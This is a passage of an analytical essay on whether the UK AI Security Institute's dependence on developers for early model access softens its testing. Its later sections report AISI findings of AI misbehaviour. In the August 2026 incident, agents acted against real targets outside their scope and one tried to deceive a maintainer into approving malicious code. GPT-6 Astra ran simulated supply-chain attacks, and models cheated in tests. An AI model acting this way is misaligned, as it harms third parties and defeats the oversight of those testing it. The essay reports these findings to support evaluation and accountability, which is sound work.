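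Europe's experience is also evidence against retaliation for AISI's August findings. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in the same week as the Financial Times report, after months of talks, but like AISI it did not get Mythos 5.1. ENISA had no part in the August findings, so its exclusion is easier to explain by a general limit on foreign access.

OpenAI is the most useful comparison. AISI's testers had also caught OpenAI's agents taking unauthorised actions that August, and both developers had received bad publicity from the findings. OpenAI still gave the institute its most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before the model's release in early September.

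The two cases differ in other ways, though. OpenAI intended Astra for the general public, while Mythos 5.1 had relaxed safeguards and went only to vetted organisations. Washington had also ordered Anthropic, not OpenAI, to cut off foreigners in June, and Anthropic had been in open dispute with the administration. It had more to fear than OpenAI from giving a powerful model to a foreign government without permission. If that fear explains the refusal, AISI's August report was not a reason for it.

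### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. Two days earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico cited two anonymous sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, but a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The stated reason was to secure American systems before Washington's partners received the models. The US official called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

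Some later accounts conflate the two events. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, for example, claims that the White House request led Anthropic to keep Mythos 5.1 from British testers. But Anthropic released that model on 1 September, more than three weeks before anyone reported the request, so the claim can be true only if the White House had made the request, or an earlier one like it, by the end of August.

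The US government may well have asked Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI. A US official spoke of an existing policy, and Politico treated the model's absence from AISI as a sign that Anthropic was complying. According to Minval Politika, some Whitehall officials suspected an American request as soon as the refusal became known, about two weeks before Politico's story, but they had no confirmation. Anthropic's announcement had said it was coordinating with the US government over who would get the model next, and CNBC's earlier report about partner lists suggests that this coordination was more than a courtesy.

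There is also evidence against an earlier request. Bloomberg, in a report carried by Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, described the request as a change in American policy, which contradicts the official's claim that it was nothing new. If the policy already covered every frontier model, AISI's early access to Astra also needs explaining. American testers may have finished with Astra first, which would fit the reported request because it concerned the order of testing, not a permanent ban. An earlier request is still the most likely explanation for the Mythos 5.1 refusal, but Anthropic has not confirmed it, and neither government has publicly tied the request to that model.

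It is also unclear how much access AISI lost after the request. ITPro described the news as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. But Politico had reported only that the White House made the request, and its evidence that Anthropic complied was that the company had withheld Mythos 5.1, the model from the first refusal. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The Indian Express notes that British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. AISI may have missed all three models launched on 22 September, or it may have tested some of them before the request arrived.

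The request also made it harder to tell whether Anthropic had a policy of withholding early access. After the Mythos 5.1 refusal, The Next Web suggested watching the company's next frontier launch. If AISI received that model early, the refusal would look like an exception. The next launch was Opus 5.5, and by then a refusal could have reflected either Anthropic's own wishes or the White House's.

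Observers who blamed Washington gave reasons unconnected with AISI's reports. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, argued that the US increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On that view, a British-led network of institutes with early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Preston Byrne, a lawyer, instead pointed to Britain's regulation of online speech. Both were giving opinions on social media about motives they could not observe. If either is right, AISI could have lost its access even if its reports had been entirely favourable.

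### How access returned

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request and that American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the White House. The Straits Times carried a Reuters summary of the report, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions.

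Narayan announced the result the next day in a speech at Imperial College London. He said the government had worked with Washington and the developers to "retain" AISI's early access, though the institute had lost some of it. The talks took place at the United Nations General Assembly in New York and at a gathering of AI developers that King Charles III hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan credited the king's event with helping to secure the breakthrough. The Telegraph credited Narayan's own lobbying.

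These accounts describe a settlement between governments. They contain no evidence that AISI promised less critical reports in return, though such a private promise would be hard to detect.

The evidence that access fully returned is weaker than the headlines suggest. Narayan said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the White House's reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. His announcement therefore doesn't establish that AISI has received Mythos 5.1. The length of the interruption is also uncertain. The usual figure of 17 days is the time between newspaper reports on 24 September and 11 October, but the White House could have made its request well before the first report and withdrawn it before the second.

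### What caused each episode

The table gives the best-supported cause of each episode.

| Episode | Stated reason | Earlier unfavourable AISI finding | How access returned | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several developers slow to share models, early 2024 | Testing was hard to arrange, according to Anthropic's Clark | None | Developers began sharing during 2024 | Commercial and practical |
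| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | None known; Google said it kept its commitments | None known | AISI reportedly received the model after its release | Unknown, perhaps commercial |
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | National security | April results on Mythos Preview | Washington lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July | Government instruction |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | No organisation outside the US had the model | August findings on Mythos 5 | No confirmed return | Unknown, probably government instruction |
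| White House request to OpenAI and Anthropic, September 2026 | US review had to come first | August findings on both companies' agents | Washington reportedly reversed the request after British lobbying | Government instruction |

Of the five episodes in which access was withheld, two are consistent with government instruction and one with commercial motives. The cause of the other two has not been established. There is no good evidence of retaliation in any of the five. The sequence of events suggests retaliation only in the case of Mythos 5.1, and government instruction explains that case better.

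This does not clearly support either side of the debate over cooperation. AISI was on good enough terms with Anthropic to test Mythos 5 and Fable 5 early, but those terms did not protect it against an order or a request from Washington. Critics of cooperation would still need to show that AISI can repeatedly publish harsh findings and keep its access, which AISI has seldom tested in public.

A list of refusals is a poor test of retaliation on its own, because it leaves out the harsh reports that no refusal followed. Two such reports stand out in AISI's record: the April evaluation of Mythos Preview and the August findings about OpenAI's agents. In both cases the developer gave AISI its next major model before release. But if one harsh report in four led to a refusal, the chance of seeing none after two reports would still be 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, so this record is compatible with a serious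 risk of retaliation. It would take 11 harsh reports to bring that chance below 5%. If Anthropic did withhold Mythos 5.1 in retaliation, the rate so far is one refusal for every three harsh reports.

These sums also assume that outsiders see every refusal, and they probably don't. The Mythos 5.1 refusal became public because a newspaper found sources in the British government, and the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro broke out five months after the model's release. Late or incomplete deliveries may never attract attention. AISI may also have held back findings that would have provoked a refusal, in which case neither would appear in the public record.

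There is one hint that British officials expected trouble before the public heard of any. In August, before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to the newest AI models. The June order would have been reason enough for the assessment, but officials may also have known of difficulties with developers that have never become public.

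## How dependence on access can soften a tester

A developer has no reason to shut out an institute that already avoids the subjects the developer doesn't want tested. The lack of proven retaliation therefore does little to answer critics of voluntary testing, who think the threat of losing access can work even if nobody carries it out. They claim that cooperation without leverage is capture, because a tester that can't penalise firms for refusing to cooperate will drift towards their interests, whatever its staff intend.

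The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, came close to this claim in May 2024, without using the word "capture". It had spoken to dozens of people working on AI evaluation, and many of the evaluators among them thought current practices suited companies better than regulators or the public. It compared AISI's position to testing new drugs by standards set by the drug company alone, with no power to refuse approval. In its view, testing is meaningful only if the law lets a regulator keep a product off the market.

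Hatheway (2026) makes a similar case against the American arrangements in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. She accepts that CAISI's security evaluations may be rigorous, but says they are "not independent of industry influence" because the centre relies on voluntary agreements, looks mostly at national security risks, and describes itself as industry's main contact in government. She also argues that a review isn't meaningful oversight if it can't stop a release.

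*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) gives a more theoretical version of this argument. It borrows a definition of accountability that requires an overseer to be able to see what the overseen party does, make it justify itself, and impose consequences if the answer is unsatisfactory. AISI often meets the first condition, partly meets the second through its regular meetings with developers, and can't meet the third. But an institute that can't impose sanctions might still publish everything it finds, so a lack of accountability isn't the same as capture.

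### Experts on industry influence

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Under that definition, cooperation without leverage may allow capture to develop, but it is not itself capture. To show capture, a critic must also identify a harmful policy outcome and trace it to the developers' influence.

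The team held 17 online interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, six with American civil society organisations, and four with European or British policy experts. The researchers did not contact anyone who was working at the time for a company developing general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways in which industry might influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI. Two members of the team then coded the transcripts independently.

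| Channel of influence | Meaning | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Shaping which issues policymakers attend to | 15 |
| Advocacy | Taking part directly in policymaking | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers who advise policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Shaping what policymakers know | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from industry's prestige | 7 |
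| Media capture | Influencing press coverage that reaches policymakers | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence it had. Most feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none at all.

The counts show how many interviews identified each channel after the expert had seen a list, but they don't measure how much any channel changed a decision. The interviews were about policymaking in general and took place before AISI had published any test results. The counts are therefore useful here mainly as a guide to where to look. A testing institute has an agenda too, so if the experts are right about agenda-setting, its choice of tests is a good place to start.

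### The choice of risks

If dependence shaped that choice, an institute would concentrate on dangers that developers want help with. It would avoid subjects that could embarrass them without helping them, such as biased answers or the misuse of personal data.

The early record fits this prediction. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report*, the institute's first published exercise covered security dangers and autonomy, but not bias or privacy. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compared 186 release reports from developers with 248 outside sources and found that the developers' reporting on subjects such as bias and privacy was also sparse and often superficial.

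However, there are innocent explanations. One expert interviewed for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) pointed out that testers checking whether a model helps with weapons know what threats to look for, while harmful output is harder to define for discrimination. When it founded AISI, the UK government also argued that only governments can run national security evaluations because these require very sensitive knowledge. It makes sense for a public body to begin with work that nobody else can do. Ministers also have their own reasons to care more about bioweapons than about biased answers.

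The AI Security Institute (AISI) has also widened its scope. In June 2026 it released RealityTest, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems disclose their identity when users ask, in five languages and in text and speech. And security tests can badly embarrass developers, as AISI's August findings about Mythos 5 did.

The narrow early scope is documented, but the developers' role in it is only an inference. A stronger test would compare the risks an institute examines in models it needs permission to access with those it examines in models anyone can download. If it measured bias only in the downloadable models, a lack of expertise could not explain the difference.

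### The version and the time allowed

A tester can only judge the model it receives. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns of a "bait-and-switch", in which a tester evaluates one version and the public gets another. Small changes to a product can alter its behaviour unpredictably and may override its safety features, so testers may learn little about the later version from evaluating the earlier one.

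Testing a version that differs from the final product, as CAISI sometimes does, doesn't by itself show deference. If dependence on access made a tester deferential, the public version would tend to be worse than the tested one, and the tester would not mention the difference. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes this as a weakness in the system and does not say it caught a company doing it. In some known cases the tested version is the more dangerous one, because testers often ask for models with their safeguards removed.

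An institute could check by repeating a few of its tests on the public version on launch day. If it had the staff to do this but regularly chose not to, deference would become a more plausible explanation.

According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, testers in 2024 could usually only prompt a model through an API and could not examine its training data. A testing institute might accept these limits to stay on good terms with the developer, and then leave them out of its report. But a developer can volunteer much deeper access, as OpenAI did for AISI in 2025.

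Testing time is easier to measure than depth. If dependence on access softened an institute's testing, the institute would accept shorter testing periods from the developers it most feared losing, and its reports would not mention the tests it had dropped. Developers have supplied some models late, but we don't know whether AISI softened any conclusion as a result. It would help if every report gave the date the model arrived and listed the tests the institute had no time to run.

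A short deadline can also make inspectors lenient, even when the firm played no part in setting it. Braithwaite and colleagues watched American nursing-home inspectors handle "plans of correction", in which a home explains how it will fix a failing. One inspector told them that the team would approve anything "the least bit acceptable" because it had so few days for each plan. Some inspection teams never read the plans, leaving that to their supervisors, and the system paid for no follow-up to check that a plan had worked. These inspectors had legal powers, and the inspection system, not the homes, set their deadlines.

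### Between the draft and the published report

Developers have good reasons to see a report before it is published. They can correct factual errors, point out trade secrets and fix flaws before criminals learn of them. AISI itself keeps some details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game its tests, according to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*.

A missing paragraph therefore proves very little. A better sign of softening is a change that none of these reasons explains, such as a milder headline when the evidence has stayed the same, or a delay that continues long after the problem is fixed. An outsider would need the drafts, the developer's comments and the dates to detect such a change. Disputes over redaction occasionally make part of this process public, but no dispute arises when a tester gives in without objecting.

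The UK government originally promised "publicly accountable evaluations". An institute can keep secrets and still meet that standard if it explains what kinds of material it removed from a report and who asked it to. Without that explanation, readers can't tell whether the institute removed material to keep a secret or to protect the developer.

### What staff learn not to say

The effect is hardest to observe before there is a draft. A tester who hopes to work with the same engineers again may decide not to pursue an awkward result, though nobody has asked her to stop. She may believe that the result was minor.

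De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, use a mathematical model to explain how a firm can encourage such behaviour without making an offer. The firm publicly hires officials who treated it leniently, and the remaining officials see that leniency can lead to a job. Because the hiring is legal and visible, it sends a clearer signal than a secret bribe. If anyone complains, the firm can say that it hired a skilled person. Their argument concerns jobs, but access could work in the same way. If a developer gave its best access to testers whose last reports it had liked, other testers would see that pleasing the developer leads to better access.

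The evidence on whether the prospect of an industry job softens officials is mixed. VoxEU's *Revolving doors and regulatory capture* reports that American patent examiners grant considerably more patents to the firms that eventually hire them. It considers capture the most likely explanation, and finds that this leniency lowers the quality of patents. But Zheng, in *The revolving door*, describes a growing number of studies that find no clear capture effect, or find that officials who might move to industry are more aggressive. Being tough can show future employers how good an official is. Eckstein, Granov and Shillo (2026), in *Leave the Door Open?*, criticize the debate for still treating very different job moves as a single practice.

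An AI tester could easily have both incentives at once. Breaking a famous model's safeguards advertises her skills, so she has a strong reason to find flaws. But she can impress the developer by reporting a flaw privately, and the prospect of a job there gives her no reason to insist on publishing it.

*In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) tries to measure capture directly among Australian nursing-home inspectors. It identifies three distinct attitudes where others had assumed one: identification with the industry, sympathy with the problems that homes faced in meeting standards, and a lack of toughness. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes. The other two attitudes were more common among inspectors who hoped to move into an industry job.

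But neither these attitudes nor the inspectors' careers explained much about how strictly they enforced the rules. On this evidence, a friendly weekly call between AISI and OpenAI is a poor guide to whether AISI's report will be lenient. The comparison is limited because the Australian inspectors had official standards to apply, while AI testers have more freedom to decide what counts as a serious failure, so their attitudes may matter more.

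Makkai and Braithwaite also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency over time. An institute could soften this way even if no one there changed their mind. Published evaluations can't show whether AISI or CAISI is losing its strictest testers, but personnel records and interviews with former staff could.

### Inspectors who had legal powers

The case of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York suggests that a lack of leverage is not the only cause of deference. The New York Fed supervises some of the largest American banks, and its examiners had legal powers over them and did not depend on an invitation. Even so, after the financial crisis it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine its own failings.

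Beim's 2009 report nevertheless described a culture too averse to risk to respond quickly to new problems. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), the report said a number of people believed that supervisors had "paid excessive deference to banks" and had been less aggressive in finding problems and following them up. One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officers asked Beim to remove that quotation, but he refused. He said they gave no argument and were simply embarrassed.

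The report records what staff believed and does not measure how many problems they missed. But the staff were describing their own workplace and had little to gain by making it look bad. In the argument over the quotation, even an organisation with considerable legal authority tried to soften a report about itself, and an outsider kept the sentence in. An institute in Beim's position would have had to wonder whether the bank would invite it back.

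*The Benefits of Capture* (Reiss, 2012) describes a worse example from aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) oversight of Southwest Airlines. An inspector apparently warned of fatigue cracks in the airline's aircraft as early as 2003, but nothing happened because the FAA official who oversaw its maintenance was close to its senior managers. FAA staff let the airline fly problem aircraft and even told it about inspections in advance. The agency had leverage, since it proposed a $10.2 million penalty in 2008, but its local staff had chosen for years not to use it.

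These cases show that powers are not enough to prevent deference. Inspectors also deferred for other reasons, including friendship, embarrassment and too little time, which a British statute would not remove from AISI. But the cases don't show that powers make no difference, because every inspector in them had some, and the same inspectors might have been more deferential without them. Braithwaite and colleagues argue that inspectors who rely on cooperation with no deterrent behind it risk having their bluff called. They also think that deterrence alone produces paperwork from firms that have no real commitment to improve.

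Their own research includes a case in which inspectors became less deferential. In the late 1980s, American inspectors routinely accepted that nursing homes tied elderly residents to chairs and beds, if a doctor had signed an order. In 1990, new nursing-home laws took effect after a national campaign against the practice. Inspectors began to ask why a resident needed the restraint, and whether the managers knew that other homes had done without it. One Chicago home cut its restraints from 147 to 17 that year. The inspectors had legal powers throughout. The law, public opinion and the questions inspectors were willing to ask had all changed, and it is hard to say which mattered most.

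### Shared aims or deference

Defenders of cooperation say a tester may instead be polite because it wants the same thing as the developer. Neither AISI nor OpenAI wants ChatGPT to give someone instructions for a biological weapon. If AISI privately reports a flaw and OpenAI fixes it, both have done their jobs.

Reiss argues that industry often has information nobody else has, and is more willing to give it to a friendly regulator. She sees the difference between capture and collaboration as either a matter of degree or a judgment people make afterwards from the results. The FAA's record supports her point that closeness can help as well as harm. The FAA indulged Southwest, but it also ran voluntary reporting programmes that, by one estimate, produced about 900,000 safety reports. Reiss doesn't claim that these programmes caused the fall in fatal accidents, and she presents her article as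 an agenda for research. Her test is also hard to apply to AI, because outsiders see so few of the results.

Cases in which the developer's interests and the public's diverge can help show whether a tester defers to the developer or just shares its aims. A developer may decide that a flaw is too expensive to fix, for example, or the tests may contradict a safety claim in its advertising. Or the developer may have repaired the flaw, but publication would reveal how careless it had been. In such cases, a tester that shares only the developer's wish for safe models would still want the public to know, while a deferential tester would find a reason to wait. Private reports followed by quick repairs don't distinguish the two, since we would expect them from either kind of tester.

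AISI has faced at least one case of this kind. It published its August findings about Mythos 5 and OpenAI's agents even though Anthropic was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. This is good evidence that dependence has not silenced AISI, but weaker evidence that it reports less dramatic findings, which an institute could leave out much more easily.

To judge those explanations, somebody would need a full list of the serious flaws the institute had found, including the ones it reported only in private. The list would show when each flaw was found, repaired and made public, and the reason for any delay. A parliamentary committee or public auditor could examine it in confidence. If the institute published promptly about companies whose models it could get without permission, but waited months after the repair when it needed the company's next model, shared aims would be a poor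 explanation for the difference.

The comparison would work better for AISI than for CAISI. Many of the models that anyone can download come from Chinese companies, and CAISI has instructions to protect American industry from foreign regulation, so it might treat American developers more gently even if it didn't fear losing access to their models.

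## Why a clean result needs a tester that can report failure

A testing institute may publish no serious flaws in a model because the model has none, because the tester missed one, or because the tester found one and told only the developer. Outsiders see the same clean result in all three cases, so its value as evidence depends on how likely the tester was to find and publish a serious flaw if there was one.

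### How much a clean result should reassure

Suppose 200 of 1,000 AI models have a serious flaw, and a tester never raises a false alarm. If its disclosure rate is 0.1, it publishes findings about 20 of the flawed models. The other 180 get a clean result, and so do all 800 sound ones. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a model is flawed only from 20% to 18.4% (180 of 980).

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the general form. If p is the chance of a flaw before the test and c is the disclosure rate, the chance that a model with a clean result is flawed is

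p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

The chance that a model with a clean result has a flaw is the chance that a model has a flaw and gets a clean result, divided by the overall chance of a clean result.

| Disclosure rate | Flawed models with a clean result | All clean results | Chance of a flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 180 | 980 | 18.4% |
| 0.4 | 120 | 920 | 13.0% |
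| 0.7 | 60 | 860 | 7.0% |

The rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 are among the limits that a developer would tolerate in the earlier model of its choice.

This calculation can understate the value of a tester that gets flaws repaired in private. Suppose a tester finds 80% of serious flaws but publishes only one in eight of those it finds, which again gives a disclosure rate of 0.1. If the developer repairs every flaw it hears about, only the 40 flaws that the tester missed remain among the 980 models with clean results, or 4.1%. If the developer repairs nothing, the figure is 18.4%, as before. The public sees the same clean results either way, so it has to trust that the repairs were made.

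Readers also need to know the disclosure rate, but no institute publishes one. Suppose a reader thinks a tester is equally likely to be lenient, with a rate of 0.1, or strict, with a rate of 0.7. The first clean result leaves a 13.0% chance of a flaw, the same as for a rate of 0.4. If the tester's first ten results are all clean, she should become more suspicious, because a lenient tester is much more likely to produce that record. The chance that the tester is strict falls from 50% to 21%, and the next clean result leaves a 16.2% chance of a flaw.

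If one of the ten results had been adverse, the chance that the tester is strict would rise to 68%, and the next model to get a clean result would have a 10.9% chance of being flawed. Publishing a failure therefore makes an institute's later clean results more believable. This assumes that the share of flawed models stays at one in five. A record with no failures could also mean that developers had stopped making serious mistakes, though AISI has so far got past the safeguards of every system it has examined.

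### Lizzeri's silent certifier

The economist Alessandro Lizzeri showed in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) that a certifier can prosper while revealing almost nothing. In his model, sellers know the quality of their goods but buyers don't. A single certifier can measure quality perfectly. Before any seller comes forward, it commits to a fee and a rule about what it will reveal. Buyers know the rule and compete for the goods, so they pay whatever they expect a good to be worth.

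Suppose a good is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $100. If every seller comes to the certifier, and the certifier reveals only that they came, buyers will pay $50 for a certified good. They assume that a seller who stays away has a worthless good, and offer nothing. Every seller will therefore pay up to $50 for a certificate that carries no information. If the certifier revealed more, the worst sellers would no longer pay, so it earns most by revealing nothing else. When some goods are not worth trading, it reveals only whether each good is worth trading. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

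Lizzeri's result doesn't predict that AISI will stay silent, because AISI charges no fee and has no profit to maximise. The comparison works only if AISI seeks access instead of fees and tries to attract as many developers as it can. Two other assumptions fit badly, since few customers assume the worst about an AI model that no government has tested, and the public does not know exactly what rule an institute uses to decide what to publish. Still, Lizzeri's model shows that popularity with developers is poor evidence of a tester's strictness, because its sellers all want a certificate that reveals nothing about them.

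### What the institutes say about passing and failing

Neither institute issues pass or fail verdicts. In its first published results, in May 2024, AISI replaced the models' names with colours such as Red and Purple, as Longterm Wiki notes, so readers could compare the models but not hold any company responsible. Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking* adds that such tests can't show whether a model is safe, because users may do things that the testers never tried. AISI has since named models, but it still doesn't make recommendations. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report, in December 2025, was not meant to make any.

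AISI's favourable findings are usually narrow. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found "no confirmed instances" of sabotage, but noted that two of Anthropic's models often refused to take part. A model that refuses the work can't sabotage it, so readers need to know about the refusals to judge the result.

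Such results also go out of date. The December 2025 Trends Report found early signs of capabilities linked to autonomy, but only in tightly controlled experiments, and none of the tested models had behaved harmfully of its own accord, according to Computer Weekly. Seven months later, newer models did behave that way in AISI's tests.

Setting criteria in advance would make it harder for an institute to soften a result afterwards. AISI's main reports of 2026 give no score at which a model should stay off the market. The nearest thing to an advance criterion was a prediction about Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it and expected it to defeat every model released in 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Mathur reports in *OpenAI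 GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it completed.

AISI disclosed that test's limits when it published the results on 1 December, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists them. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration error let the models start closer to their target than intended. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

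### The August 2026 report on live internet access

On 4 August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that day. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine comparison of two cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent tries to break into. Seven models made 122 runs on them, including 43 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous activity.

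AISI counted 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are poor estimates of how often each model misbehaves, because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions were part of one Mythos 5 agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

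In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public open-source project into approving malicious code. The maintainer refused. According to Scientific American, AISI considered the case its clearest example of an agent using sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically instructed to. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. The agents hadn't broken out of their sandbox, the closed environment that separates them from AISI's other systems, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

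AISI accepted part of the blame. It had not built real-time monitoring for the test, and it had been slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. But some agents broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed to solve it. OpenAI adds that the prompt told the agents which networks were in scope and named several systems that were not.

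AISI told OpenAI about the incident on 3 August, a day before publication, which left the company little time to argue over the wording. But AISI had to tell GitHub, which hosts the project, and other affected parties, so the incident might well have become public anyway.

### The September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra

AISI had more choice about reporting its next adverse finding, because nobody outside the test had been harmed. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's newest model would do in a simulation what agents had done on the live internet in July. A supply-chain attack puts harmful code into software that other people will build into their own. AISI again turned off the model's cyber classifiers, and OpenAI gave AISI full access to the model's reasoning traces.

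The team used an automated process to write 100 scenarios and ran each five times. In most, the model took over a difficult cybersecurity test partway through, with notes on earlier attempts that had all failed and internet access that somebody seemed to have left on by accident. The whole environment was simulated, with other AI models, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, playing the computers and people that the tested model dealt with. AI judges then graded the results, and researchers checked the judges' work.

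GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 faced fewer scenarios. The other two rates are lower bounds for these scenarios, because some runs reached their limit while the model was still stuck on an early stage.

The researchers then added one sentence to the instructions, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. This comparison used the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most often in early testing, so it shows how much a clear instruction helps but not how often the model would attack elsewhere. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, while the two older models never asked.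 Astra always got the same automated reply, which told it to go on and use its best judgement, and it treated that reply as permission in 44% of runs.

OpenAI's own tests were much more favourable. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Both results may be true, because ordinary coding work seldom resembles a cybersecurity test in which every legitimate approach has failed. But a customer who saw only OpenAI's comparison would have concluded that the new model was safer in every respect.

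OpenAI's system card included results from an early version of AISI's tests, but Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the launch announcement left them out. Socket sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in the subject. AISI published its full account on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model.

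### A tally of public reports

The table covers reports since November 2024 in which the AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed particular models. It relies mainly on AISI's own list of posts, plus the December report on Zero Energy. The last column separates flaws, meaning misbehaviour by the model, from dangerous skills, which a developer may be happy to advertise.

| Published | Models | Access | Main result | Severity |
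|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Before release | None in AISI's summary | Unrated |
| December 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | Before release | None in AISI's summary | Unrated |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | Before release for Opus 4.5 | None in AISI's summary | Unrated |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Restricted model | Much better at simulated attacks | Dangerous skill |
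| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Unstated | Second model to complete a simulated attack | Dangerous skill |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) and V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | Public weights | Four to seven months behind closed models | Dangerous skill |
| July 2026 | Several, including GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Unstated | Every model sometimes cheated | Flaw, in tests |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Public weights | Behind leading US models | Dangerous skill |
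| August 2026 | Mythos 5 (Anthropic) and GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Safeguards off | 19 unsanctioned actions | Flaw, with real targets |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Before release, safeguards off | Complete simulated attacks in 29% of runs | Flaw, in simulation |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Safeguards off; GPT-6.2 before release | Broke into a well-defended simulated network | Dangerous skill |

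Three of the 11 reports lead with a flaw, all from July 2026 or later. In the first, AISI counted an action as cheating if it helped the model reach its goal and was either out of scope or explicitly forbidden. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The full reports from 2024 and 2025 may contain worse news than their summaries. In 2026, AISI also published two studies of attacks on companies' defences, one on the best-defended models and the other on internal monitors, but its summaries don't name the companies.

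AISI's disclosure rate is therefore above zero, even for developers whose next model it wants to test. Nobody outside the institute knows how many serious flaws it found and kept private, so the tally can't show how far above zero the rate is. The August report followed an accident, and AISI modelled the September tests on that accident and similar ones at the developers. This timing limits what outsiders can infer, because AISI may have become more willing to publish, or the models may have started to behave worse.

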